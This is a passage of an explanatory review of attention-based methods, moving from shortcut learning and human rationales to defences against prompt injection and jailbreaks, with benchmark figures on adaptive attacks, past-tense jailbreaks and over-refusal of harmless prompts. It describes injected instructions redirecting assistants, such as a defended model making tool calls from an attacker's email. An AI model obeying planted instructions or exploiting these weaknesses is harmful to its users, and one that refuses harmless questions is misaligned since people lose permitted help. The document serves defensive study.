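Researchers can also use a mark to change the training images. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared the two uses on small pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. The researchers planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the class, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut agreed with the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, and every image had an exact outline of the object.

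Penalties on the saliency map raised the share of the map that fell on the object by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy on images with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies of the images that showed only the object raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The copies helped most with corner squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, both of which they leave out. The gains were smaller and less consistent for a colour cast, which stays on the object.

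Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on the same test images, so these figures are if anything too favourable to all the methods. They give little support for judging guidance by how good the map looks. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) still trains vision transformers by rewarding relevance inside a mask and penalising it outside, so it too should be evaluated on the model's behaviour as well as its maps.

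### Words that people mark as reasons

In text, the counterpart of a box is a human rationale, the words an annotator marks as the reason for a label. In "I hate this movie", the rationale for "negative" would be "hate". Language models such as BERT use attention weights in their computation, so the supervision can act on a part of the model itself. Researchers usually supervise the attention weights of the special token whose final vector BERT uses for classification. This leaves the other tokens' attention unconstrained, along with any heads the penalty doesn't cover.

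Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2022) used this method for natural language inference, the sentence-pair task with the misleading negation words. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They divided all the target attention among the words people had marked, and penalised the squared difference between these targets and the model's weights. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made the models more robust, and that supervising the three best heads worked better than the other selections tried.

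Such a gain doesn't prove that the marked words matter. Other researchers had reported improvements from spreading attention over all tokens, and even from steering it away from informative ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore trained BERT and a newer model, DeBERTa, in four ways:

- with no attention penalty
- with the human rationales as the target
- with the same number of randomly chosen words, taken from outside the rationale where possible
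- with a penalty that spreads attention over the whole text

The study used two sets of film reviews, a set of posts labelled for hate speech and a set of comments for or against a topic, and also tested the models on data from other sources. Attention penalties helped most when there were only 100 or 200 training examples, and random words often helped about as much as human rationales. Spreading the attention made little difference.

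Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the penalty works like added noise and makes memorising harder. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so that the models could learn only by memorising individual examples. Models trained without a penalty began to memorise the training set after about 100 steps (BERT) or 70 (DeBERTa), while those trained with one did not. The curves for human-chosen and random words looked much alike.

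Herrewijnen and colleagues may have made the two conditions more similar than necessary by how they set the targets. They applied softmax to ones for marked words and zeros for the rest, which gives a marked word only e (about 2.7) times the weight of an unmarked one. In a 200-word review with 20 marked words, the target puts just 23% of the attention on the marked words, compared with 10% if all words were weighted equally. Stacey and colleagues' targets put all the attention on marked words. Some of the other penalties Herrewijnen and colleagues tried don't have this weakness, but none was best overall.

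### When the marked words matter

Herrewijnen and colleagues then planted a shortcut in a set of 500 film reviews. In some of them, they ended sentences with exclamation marks if the review was positive and question marks if it was negative. They tested the models on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the marks swapped. The table gives the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, with the shortcut in 75% of the training reviews. The penalty is the squared difference for BERT and the absolute difference for DeBERTa.

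| Model | Target of the penalty | Unmodified reviews | Reversed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| BERT | random words | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| BERT | human rationales | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa | none | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa | random words | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa | human rationales | 0.94 | 0.37 |

Here the human rationales helped more than random words did. The random words never included an exclamation mark or a question mark, so both targets drew attention away from the punctuation, but only the rationales drew it towards words that express an opinion. For BERT, this made a large difference on unmodified reviews. The advantage did not hold for every penalty, though. With the squared difference, DeBERTa scored the same with human and random targets.

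BERT had learned to use words such as "hate" when there was no shortcut, but it still followed the reversed punctuation almost every time it conflicted with those words. By the definition used here, the penalty had not suppressed the punctuation feature. Stronger penalties with human rationales did improve the score on reversed punctuation when half of the training reviews contained the shortcut.

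Marks therefore seem most valuable when the labels alone don't determine which feature the model should use, as in Waterbirds-100 and the reviews with planted punctuation. On ordinary text with few examples, much of the gain apparently comes from reduced overfitting, which random marks also provide without human annotation. Any study that credits human marks for a gain should include random marks as a control.

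If developers already know the shortcut, marking it directly may work better than marking the good evidence. Ghitu and colleagues planted decoys in film reviews and penalised BERT's gradients on features marked as irrelevant. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0.1% with ordinary training to 64.7% with RRR and 83.0% with the search version of R4. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Herrewijnen and colleagues, because the reviews and planted cues differ and the R4 result varied by about 12 points between runs.

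## Gates between trusted and untrusted text in language models

An application that fetches a web page already has a record of which words came from outside, so nobody has to mark them by hand, as a person must mark the telling words in a film review. Shilov and colleagues use this record in their defence, Heads of Security. They leave the language model unchanged and train small gates that control how much each attention head draws on outside text.

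### A table of gates for each head

The application first assigns every token to a trusted, untrusted or template channel. The trusted channel contains the system's instructions, the user's request and the model's own output. The untrusted channel contains text that tools return, such as web pages, emails and files. The template channel contains the markers that separate messages.

Each head has a 3 × 3 table of gate values, with an entry for every combination of reading channel and read channel. A head can therefore have one setting for how the answer draws on the web page and another for how the words of the web page draw on each other. When token i reads token j, their attention score becomes

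s_ij + log σ(g)

where g is the table entry for their two channels and σ is the sigmoid. As described above, this multiplies the token's share by σ(g) before softmax rescales the shares.

Suppose "count" from the user and "send" from the web page both score 2, so each would normally get half the attention. The gate is 0.1 for untrusted text and 1 for trusted text, although a sigmoid only comes very close to 1.

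| Token | Score | Gate σ(g) | Score + log gate | exp | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| count | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 7.39 | 0.91 |
| send | 2 | 0.1 | −0.30 | 0.74 | 0.09 |

If both tokens were trusted, the same gate would multiply both shares and softmax would cancel it, leaving 0.5 for each. The gates therefore don't change the head's output when all of an input's tokens share one channel.

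Real prompts don't quite meet this condition, because even a fully trusted prompt contains template markers, which have separate gates. If the gates are 1 for trusted text and 0.9 for template markers, a trusted token and a template marker with equal scores would get weights of 0.53 and 0.47. GPT-OSS-20B, the second model in the experiments, also has a built-in attention sink with its own gate, so after training the model may treat even a single-channel input slightly differently.

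The gates cannot distinguish an instruction on a web page from the rest of the page, since both are untrusted. The method therefore relies on attention heads having different functions. If one head mostly helps the model select which instruction to follow and another helps it count letters, training can close the first head's gate to the web page and leave the second's open.

### Training on pairs of answers

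Heads of Security takes its training method from SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the language model itself. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which Shilov and colleagues compare with their gates.

Each training example has a request, some outside text with a stray instruction in it, and two answers. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the outside text reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred answer is an omelette recipe and the rejected answer is about yoga. The undefended model produces the preferred answer from the text without the stray instruction and the rejected answer from the stray instruction alone, so nobody has to write either of them.

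The training objective, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with its original version. Let r_pref be the probability that the model now gives to the preferred answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and let r_rej be the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss is

L = −log σ(β(log r_pref − log r_rej))

Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at 0.693. With β = 0.1, the value Shilov and colleagues use, making the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely lowers the loss to 0.489. SecAlign can lower the loss by changing how the model processes text in general. Heads of Security can change only the gates, so it has to lower the loss by redirecting attention.

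For Llama-3.3-70B, this means training 80 layers × 64 heads × 9 table entries = 46,080 numbers, compared with 349 million for SecAlign. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures are 18,432 and 38 million.

A defence with few trained parameters can still use many labelled examples. The dataset for GPT-OSS-20B has 16,434 training pairs, almost one for every gate value, and another 1,826 for validation. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 51,000 examples to train only about 20,000 parameters, which make up five artificial tokens placed before the input.

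These pairs need no human labelling, unlike boxes around birds, and far fewer might be enough. *SecAlign* (2024), which introduced the original version of the fine-tuning defence, reports that the defence still had much lower attack success than an earlier one, StruQ, when it was trained on only 20% of the samples. Shilov and colleagues trained all their gates for a given model on one dataset, so how many pairs the gates need is unknown.

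### Position as a spurious feature

The training pairs can contain spurious features. The original SecAlign always put the stray instruction at the end of the outside text. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to ignore the last instruction. When a user asked such a model to read a file of the landlord's notices and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty answer, because the user's request was the last instruction in the input.

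Their remedy, which resembles a balanced set, was to put about half of the stray instructions at the beginning of the outside text, so that position no longer indicated what to ignore. With this change, the fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B completed 84.5% of the tasks on AgentDojo, a test of tool-using assistants, up from 15.5%.

Models can still pick up other habits from the training format during fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues gave the models standard exam questions with all the text marked as trusted. In some tests, the same message included worked examples before the question.

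| Model and defence | GSM8K, 1 example | MMLU, 5 examples | MMLU-Pro, no examples | MMLU-Pro, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, none | 93.6 | 82.3 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, SecAlign | 70.9 | 54.4 | 71.6 | 59.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, gates | 92.3 | 80.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, none | 93.7 | 82.8 | 67.8 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, SecAlign | 2.0 | 28.4 | 68.6 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gates | 93.2 | 82.4 | 67.9 | 54.8 |

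GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, while MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. The fine-tuned Llama often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. It did this much less often when each example had its own turn in the conversation, the format Chen and colleagues used in their own tests. The model's score with five examples then rose to 81.7% on MMLU and 54.0% on MMLU-Pro.

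The fine-tuned model had similar trouble in conversations. In one, it was asked about Thai food and then given a task about chocolate chip cookies, but it wrote a recipe for Pad Thai. When outside text appeared in the second of three turns, it completed only 43% of the tasks in that turn. The undefended and gated models stayed close to 100% throughout.

Shilov and colleagues attribute the difference to how little the gates can learn. When they trained both defences on GPT-OSS-20B with the same pairs, only SecAlign learned the shortcut. Their explanation is plausible because a gate value depends on the channels of two tokens and never on their position or wording, so no table of gate values could encode "ignore the last instruction". The gates also slightly affect fully trusted prompts, lowering the MMLU score from 82.3% to 80.0%.

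### Results against adaptive attacks

Shilov and colleagues tested the defences against fixed injections and adaptive ones, which an attacker improves by trying them on a model. The table gives attack success rates on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text to try to make an assistant use a tool of the attacker's choice. The adaptive figures are for the most successful attacker in each case.

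| Model | Injections | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | adaptive | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | fixed | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | adaptive | 99% | 82% | 1% |

If tested only on the fixed injections, all three versions of GPT-OSS-20B would have looked equally safe. The gates helped a great deal against the adaptive injections, while SecAlign helped only slightly. Chen and colleagues had already acknowledged that strong adaptive attacks defeat SecAlign. In one of their tests, an attack with access to the model's internals succeeded against the fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the undefended model.

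The 10% and 1% success rates may understate what a better attacker could do. On both models, the most successful attacker against the gates had been trained against SecAlign. The attacker trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B reached only 3% in the final test. Only 3.2% of its attempts during training had succeeded, so it had few successes to learn from. The low rates show that this method of attack rarely works against the gates, but another method might work better.

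An attack counts as successful only if the assistant's first tool call names the attacker's tool, so a response without any tool call counts as a failed attack. A defence that made the assistant reluctant to use tools would therefore score well here, and the results on ordinary tasks below are needed to interpret these scores.

A further test measured how much computation an attacker with full access to the model's internals needed to succeed in half of the cases. On GPT-OSS-20B, the gates raised this from about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case on AgentDojo, and from about 0.9 × 10¹⁶ to 3.0 × 10¹⁶ on InjecAgent. Attacking either the undefended model or SecAlign took roughly a third as much computation. An attacker with this access and enough computing power can still succeed against the gates.

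The same test was so resource-intensive on Llama-3.3-70B that Shilov and colleagues ran only 20 cases. The attack succeeded in 12 cases against the undefended model, 6 against SecAlign and 7 against the gates. Both defences appear to help, but a difference of one case is too small to tell which is better.

### The cost on ordinary tasks

A secure assistant must still be able to do its work, so Shilov and colleagues measured both security and task performance on four benchmarks with Llama-3.3-70B. This time, the injections did not adapt to the defence. AgentDojo covers office work, messaging, banking and travel. AgentDyn adds shopping, software projects and daily errands. In WASP, the assistant browses websites, and in LLMail it summarises emails.

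| Benchmark | Tasks completed: none / SecAlign / gates | Attack success: none / SecAlign / gates |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.7 / 67.0 / 58.5 | 23.1 / 2.1 / 0.9 |
| AgentDyn | 33.7 / 41.7 / 18.3 | 18.5 / 5.4 / 1.4 |
| WASP | 66.5 / 62.7 / 62.2 | 7.6 / 2.4 / 1.4 |
| LLMail | 80.2 / 84.6 / 82.4 | 2.1 / 12.7 / 0.0 |

The completion rates come from runs without attacks, except on LLMail, where every run includes one.

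The gated model has the lowest attack success rate on all four benchmarks, and on three of them it completes almost as many tasks as the undefended model. On AgentDyn, the share of completed tasks falls by nearly half, from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign completes more tasks than the undefended model. Shilov and colleagues don't explain the drop. More of the AgentDyn tasks may depend on directions found in outside text, which the gates make harder to follow.

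SecAlign raises attack success on LLMail from 2.1% to 12.7%. The fine-tuned model made tool calls in 30% of cases, although the user had asked only for a summary, and it sometimes took the recipient and text for a new email from the attacker's message.

Completion rates also vary between studies, so only figures from the same study are comparable. Chen and colleagues report 84.5% on AgentDojo for their fine-tuned Llama, while Shilov and colleagues measured 67.0%.

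### Why one setting for all heads is not enough

Shilov and colleagues tested whether reducing attention to untrusted text would provide most of the benefit without training thousands of gates. They gave every head in GPT-OSS-20B the same fixed gate for untrusted text. The table compares several strengths of this uniform gate with gates learned at three learning rates. A higher learning rate changes the gates more at each training step. All figures come from runs with injections.

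| Gates | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDyn, tasks completed | AgentDyn, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 23.8 | 47.3 | 38.2 |
| Uniform, share × 0.24 | 60.8 | 11.1 | 50.5 | 24.3 |
| Uniform, share × 0.095 | 50.8 | 1.5 | 31.6 | 5.0 |
| Uniform, share × 0.036 | 22.6 | below 0.4 | 2.7 | below 0.4 |
| Learned, rate 0.01 | 64.6 | 3.4 | 50.2 | 8.9 |
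| Learned, rate 0.05 | 61.8 | 1.7 | 45.9 | 3.9 |
| Learned, rate 0.1 | 59.6 | 1.1 | 38.8 | 0.9 |

A mild uniform gate blocks about half of the successful attacks on AgentDojo and improves task completion, perhaps because injections distract the assistant less. But using a uniform gate to lower attack success to a few per cent also stops the assistant from reading what it needs. On AgentDyn, the uniform gate at 0.095 and the learned gates at rate 0.05 let through similar shares of attacks (5.0% and 3.9%), but the assistant completes only 31.6% of the tasks with the uniform gate, compared with 45.9% with the learned ones.

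This fits the idea that different heads have different functions. A uniform gate of 0.1 reduces access to the web page as much for the head that counts letters as for the head that picks an instruction. In the trained models, most heads shift attention away from untrusted text, but a minority shift towards it (see the section on what gates show about a language model). The experiment doesn't prove that gates must vary between individual heads, because the uniform gate was also the same in every layer and for every reading channel. A separate gate for each layer might recover part of the difference.

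The last three rows also show that the training settings affect how much useful work is lost in exchange for security. The main GPT-OSS-20B results use the highest rate. Without any attack, that model completed 41.7% of AgentDyn tasks and 41.6% of WASP tasks, compared with 58.3% and 56.2% for the undefended model. Strong gates therefore reduce useful work on GPT-OSS-20B as well as on Llama.

### Giving untrusted text a different embedding

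Heads of Security leaves the tokens as they are and changes how much attention they get. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, instead change how the model represents untrusted text from the start. ASIDE takes the embedding of every untrusted token, which is the vector that represents it before the first layer, splits it into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(x, y) → (−y, x)

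A 90-degree rotation turns the pair (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The vector keeps its length, but the same word has a different vector depending on whether it came from the user or from a web page. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train, but the rest of the model has to learn to process rotated text. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on 51,800 ordinary requests with answers, none of which contained an injection.

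Heads of Security and SecAlign both need examples of attacks, but ASIDE does not. Across several models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The comparison models had markers and a written explanation identifying which text was data. An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned vector to the embeddings instead of rotating them, and it hardly improved on the comparison models.

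The approach did badly when Shilov and colleagues applied it to GPT-OSS-20B. The best version they found lost most of its ability to use tools, completing 9 of 95 tasks on AgentDojo and none of the 60 on AgentDyn. In one case, it wrote that it was fetching a to-do list but made no tool call. No attack succeeded on either benchmark, but attacks had little chance to succeed because the model hardly used tools. The model also misread outside text, inventing the contents of emails it was supposed to summarise.

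These results don't rule out rotation in general. Zverev and colleagues designed ASIDE for models without a separate reasoning stage, and Shilov and colleagues had to adapt it to a model with one. They tried eight variants, including training on SecAlign's pairs, and three of the researchers had also worked on ASIDE, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the results. A better explanation may be that full fine-tuning on single requests damages skills that those requests don't exercise. With five worked examples, ASIDE scored 52.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 68.3% for the undefended model.

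### Using attention to find and delete injections

Attention patterns can also reveal an injection after the model has read it. Hung, Ko and colleagues found in *Attention Tracker* that certain heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one during an attack. They used this shift to detect injections without training a detector.

Detection alone leaves the user without an answer if the application then refuses to continue. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, therefore locate the injected words and delete them. Their system, Rennervate, works as follows:

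1. The language model begins its answer. For each token of the outside text, Rennervate records how much attention up to 32 answer tokens pay to it in every head of every layer.
2. A small network combines these numbers, using learned weights to favour the most informative answer tokens and heads. This is much like the way attention pools patches of a tissue image.
3. The network estimates whether the token belongs to an injected instruction, and Rennervate averages its estimates over five neighbouring tokens to remove isolated errors.
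4. Rennervate deletes the flagged tokens. If more than five in a row are flagged, it also reports an attack.
5. The language model answers again, using the cleaned text.

The detector has 0.5 to 0.8 million parameters, and the language model needs no retraining. But Zhong and colleagues trained the detector on 100,000 examples in which every token was labeled as injected or not. They could label the tokens automatically because they had inserted the injections themselves.

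On test examples of the same kind, Rennervate distinguished clean from injected text with 97.9% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the language model. Its deletions reduced the attack success rate from between 61% and 86% to at most 0.2%.

The detector did less well on new tasks. In one combination of tasks it hadn't seen in training, 23.9% of attacks on Llama 3 still succeeded. Deletion also damaged legitimate text. Zhong and colleagues had an automated judge compare answers based on cleaned text with answers based on text that had never contained an injection. If nothing had been lost, the judge would prefer the cleaned version half the time. For grammar correction, it did so in only 2% to 17% of cases, because a single wrongly deleted or leftover word can spoil the result.

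Rennervate also performed well in several adaptive tests. An automated attacker with up to 20 attempts per case succeeded in at most 1% of cases on four models and in 19% on Llama 3. Zhong and colleagues used different attacks and older, smaller models than Shilov and colleagues did, so these figures don't show which defence is stronger. Rennervate removes an injection completely when its detector finds it, but an injection that the detector misses reaches the model at full strength. The channel gates weaken all outside text without having to recognise an attack.

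### The boundary between instructions and data

Heads of Security relies on someone else to label which text is trusted. In most of their tests, Shilov and colleagues labelled all tool output as untrusted. For WASP, they had to divide the web page, labelling fixed buttons as trusted and posts, titles and links as untrusted. If a developer labels an attacker's comment as trusted by mistake, the gates treat it like the user's own words. SecAlign and ASIDE also depend on this labelling.

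Some tasks also require the assistant to follow instructions in outside text. One user in AgentDojo asks the assistant to do everything on her to-do list, which is on a web page. Installing software often means following the directions that come with it. Shilov and colleagues say that strict separation applies only when the outside text is meant purely as data. They regard their gates as one part of a wider defence.

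Separation doesn't guarantee that the data are true, either. In another AgentDojo task, the assistant has to pay a bill stored in a file, using the amount and account number given there. If an attacker changes the account number, there may be no stray instruction for a gate to suppress.

The evidence for the gates comes from a single October 2026 preprint covering two models. The research team ran all the comparisons, and several members had also helped develop the attack used in the tests where the attacker had full access to the model. The team has published the code and the trained gates, but no independent replication appears to have been published.

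## Scaling attention heads to resist jailbreaks

Obidov and colleagues propose AttentionSwitch, a defence that takes its signal from inside the language model because a jailbreak has no boundary between trusted and untrusted text. The defence keeps the model frozen and multiplies the output of selected attention heads by a factor that depends on the prompt. A factor of 1 leaves a head unchanged.

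### A factor computed from the query

The factor comes from the head's query at each position in the prompt. AttentionSwitch first rescales the query so that its numbers have a root mean square of 1. If q is the rescaled query and d is how many numbers it has, the factor is

factor = exp(log 5 · tanh(u)) = 5^tanh(u), where u = (q · w)/√d + b

Each head has its own learned vector w and constant b. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the factor lies between 0.2 and 5, so the gate cannot shut a head off completely.

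For example, suppose d = 4, w = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = 0, and two of the numbers in the head's output are 0.4 and −0.2.

| Rescaled query | u | Factor | Output after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, 1) | 1 | 3.41 | 1.36 and −0.68 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 and −0.20 |
| (−1, −1, 1, −1) | −1 | 0.29 | 0.12 and −0.06 |

The first number is −2 times the second in every row, so the head passes on the same mixture at a different strength.

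The model computes the query from the current token's internal vector, which in later layers contains information from the preceding text. The same head can therefore get a different scaling factor in a harmful request than in a harmless one. The scaling stops once the model has read the prompt, but it still affects the answer because the model stores the keys and values it computed for the prompt and uses them as it writes.

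### Choosing the heads while learning the factors

AttentionSwitch scales 20% of the heads by default. Obidov and colleagues argue that the best heads to scale depend on how strongly each is scaled, so the method learns both together, in three stages:

1. For eight passes through the training prompts, it scales every head and learns the values of w and b.
2. For twelve more passes, it also learns a selection score for each head. At every step it adds random noise to the scores and scales only the top 20%. The noise gives other heads a chance to be tried.
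3. It removes the noise, keeps the heads with the highest scores, and trains their factors for another eight passes.

Picking the top 20%, like applying a hard mask, provides no gradient. The second stage therefore uses the exact selection to compute the model's output, but uses a softmax over the scores to determine how to adjust the scores.

The training target is a refusal based on the model's own usual refusals for harmful prompts, and the undefended model's answer for harmless ones, so a person only has to label each prompt as harmful or harmless. The selection of heads is fairly stable, since runs with different random seeds shared 71% to 79% of their selected heads, compared with 20% for random choices.

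### Results with 30 training prompts

Obidov and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the five models after training on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The harmful test prompts cover nine attack types. The "suspicious" prompts are harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to shoot a goal in football.

| Defence | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary prompts answered | Suspicious prompts refused | MMLU |
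|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 99.1 | 8.6 | 57.7 |
| AttentionSwitch | 96.6 | 97.7 | 10.1 | 57.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.1 | 24.6 | 81.6 | 32.4 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 95.6 | 67.6 | 32.7 | 41.8 |
| DDPO | 96.0 | 91.2 | 12.2 | 55.4 |

LoRA fine-tuning trains small matrices added to the model's weights, and DDPO, an earlier method from the same group, adds a learned vector to the input of one layer. All four defences reject about 96% of the harmful prompts. Unlike the others, AttentionSwitch does this with little harm to ordinary use.

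Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and 15 harmless prompts provide little information about what to preserve. Four of the five fine-tuned models answered between 0.4% and 13.6% of the ordinary prompts. They also scored about 24% on MMLU, where guessing gets about 25%, so the training had damaged their general abilities as well as making them refuse. The fifth, Gemma-3, still answered 96.4% of the ordinary prompts. AttentionSwitch learns only tens of thousands of parameters, so it has far less capacity to overfit.

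Scarce labels can't be the whole explanation, though. With 120 training prompts, the fully fine-tuned models still answered only 25.6% of the ordinary prompts on average. The training settings may be partly responsible.

The figure of 30 prompts also excludes the 60 labelled prompts, 30 harmful and 30 harmless, that Obidov and colleagues used to choose their settings. They used a separate program, WildGuard, to judge the answers, and its judgments matched a human annotator's in 97.2% of 540 cases.

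In a further experiment, all 15 harmful training prompts were requests with no jailbreak. The average rejection rate was 96.4%, almost the same as before. The gate evidently doesn't need to learn to recognize particular attacks, and may instead strengthen the model's existing response to harmful requests.

Results for single attack types are less consistent. On DeepSeek, one of the five models, AttentionSwitch rejected 93.2% of hand-written jailbreaks when the training set included no such prompts, but only 72.8% when it included five. With so few prompts, the choice of prompts may matter a great deal.

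### Which parts of the design matter

Obidov and colleagues removed joint selection and the query-dependent factor in turn to find out what each contributes. The table gives the average share of harmful prompts rejected, again with 30 training prompts.

| | Factor depends on the query | Fixed factor for each head |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and factors learned together | 96.6 | 82.9 |
| Heads chosen first | 92.7 | 80.8 |

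Letting the factor depend on the query adds 12 to 14 points, while joint selection adds 2 to 4. A fixed factor has to suit both harmful and harmless prompts, so it can't be very strong without worsening answers to harmless ones. Query dependence helped most on OpenChat-3.5, the model that rejected the fewest attacks without a defence. It rejected 56.3% of attacks with a fixed factor and 91.6% with a query-dependent one. On Llama-3.1, which already rejected 87.5% without a defence, the two differed by less than two points.

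The average rejection rate also depended on how many heads were scaled. It was 77.6% with 1% of heads, 96.6% with 20%, and 92.3% with all heads. Scaling all heads may give the gate more room to overfit, although results for individual models vary enough to leave some doubt about whether it is worse than scaling 20%.

### Refusing harmless questions

AttentionSwitch raised Llama-3.1's refusal rate on suspicious but harmless prompts from 7.6% to 13.2%. The rates for the other four models changed by less than two percentage points. Training on 120 prompts instead of 30 raised the average rejection rate from 96.6% to 99.1%, but also raised the average refusal rate on suspicious but harmless prompts from 10.1% to 13.0%.

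These prompts come from *XSTest* (2023), which found that models refuse safe questions because they are too sensitive to particular words. A word such as "shoot" is a spurious feature because it often occurs in harmful requests but doesn't make a request harmful. Training a defence to reject an unsafe feature can therefore make a model rely more on a spurious one.

The only other harmless prompts in the tests were general instructions and the MMLU questions. Obidov and colleagues didn't test worked examples or multi-turn conversations, which had caused trouble for SecAlign.

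### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Two further tests used attacks optimised against the defended model. AttentionSwitch rejected 85.2% of them on average, compared with 79.5% for DDPO and 59.2% with no defence. It did worst on DeepSeek, rejecting 71.5% in one test and 72.3% in the other.

With the defence, Llama-3.1 rejected one of the two attacks 78.3% of the time, up from 71.5% without it. With 235 test prompts, that gain could be partly chance. The same model rejected 99.6% of the ordinary attacks, and that result alone would have made the defence look much more effective.

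### Choosing the heads first

Two earlier defences choose the heads before deciding how to change them. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, deal with a specific weakness, in which a model refuses a harmful request in the present tense but complies when the same request is put in the past tense. Their method has three steps:

1. They trace which internal components contribute to the model's answer, and look for attention heads that appear when the past-tense version succeeds but not when it fails.
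2. They train a fixed set of factors for those heads, with a separate factor for each number in a head's output.
3. They fine-tune the whole model to refuse while these factors are in place, then remove the factors.

The last step is meant to teach the model to refuse without relying on the weak heads. On Llama-3.1, past-tense attacks succeeded 42% of the time before the defence and 8% after it. Setting the same heads to zero only reduced the rate to 29%, and using the scaling factors without fine-tuning reduced it to 13%. The MMLU score was 68.2% both before and after ASGuard.

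The defence also raised the model's refusal rate on a set of difficult but harmless prompts from 28.9% to 66.8%. On Qwen2.5, the rate rose from 12.9% to 70.5%. Increases this large are hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' description of the repair as "surgical".

In Obidov and colleagues' comparison, which used 30 training examples, ASGuard rejected 79.5% of harmful prompts, a far lower rate than AttentionSwitch's. However, Park and colleagues had designed ASGuard for one known weakness, and started from 100 harmful requests with 20 rewordings in each tense. ASGuard's method of selecting heads did better than ASGuard as a whole. When AttentionSwitch scaled the heads that ASGuard had selected, the rejection rate was 94.7%, only two points below that of joint selection.

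The second method requires no training. *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) compares how heads divide their attention between the user's request and the jailbreak text around it. It selects the heads where this division differs most between failed and successful attacks. When a new prompt arrives, a language model first locates the core request. DETAM then multiplies the selected heads' attention to that request by 5 while the model writes the first few tokens of its answer. If a head gave 10% of its attention to the request and 90% to the jailbreak text, the request's share would rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. Like the channel gates above, DETAM gates links between tokens, but it must itself find the boundary between the request and the jailbreak text.

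On LLaMA-2, an older model, the average attack success rate fell from 46.0% to 1.2%. Any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. Refusals of the harmless XSTest prompts rose from 32.0% to 66.4%, but refusals fell from 92.3% to 85.7% on another set of harmless prompts.

The choice of heads accounts for only part of the effect. In one test on Llama-3, attacks succeeded 96% of the time without a defence, 22% when the same change was applied to random heads, and 4% when it was applied to heads that Li and colleagues had selected on LLaMA-2. Directing more attention to the request evidently helps in many heads.

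### Noticing harm in order to refuse it

DETAM makes the model safer by increasing attention to the harmful request, so a test of whether attention moved away from the unsafe words would wrongly count it as a failure. Ideally, the jailbreak text around the request would not affect the answer, but the request itself must, because the model has to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

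A model that ignored whether a request was harmful would treat harmful and harmless requests alike, so it can't safely ignore harmfulness the way a bird classifier can ignore the background or an assistant can ignore a planted instruction.

The averages from Obidov and colleagues' experiments give a rough measure of how much harmfulness affects the response:

| Defence | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary prompts not answered | Difference |
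|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 0.9 | 70.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.1 | 75.4 | 20.8 |
| AttentionSwitch | 96.6 | 2.3 | 94.3 |

The two sets of prompts also differ in other ways, so the last column doesn't isolate the causal effect of harmfulness. But it suggests that AttentionSwitch makes the model's response depend more on harmfulness. Full fine-tuning comes closest to making the response independent of harmfulness, and the fully fine-tuned models are nearly useless. So a high rejection rate isn't evidence that a model ignores the unsafe feature.

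After applying ASGuard, Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of one of the original weak heads. It could still tell past tense from present with 73.4% accuracy, compared with 71.9% before the defence. They interpret the rise as a sharper representation of tense, but the figures would fit 47 and 46 correct answers out of 64, a difference of one prompt. The result does suggest that the head still carried information about tense. Most of the weak heads, including this one, no longer appeared among the components behind successful attacks, so the model had apparently learned to respond to the past tense differently.

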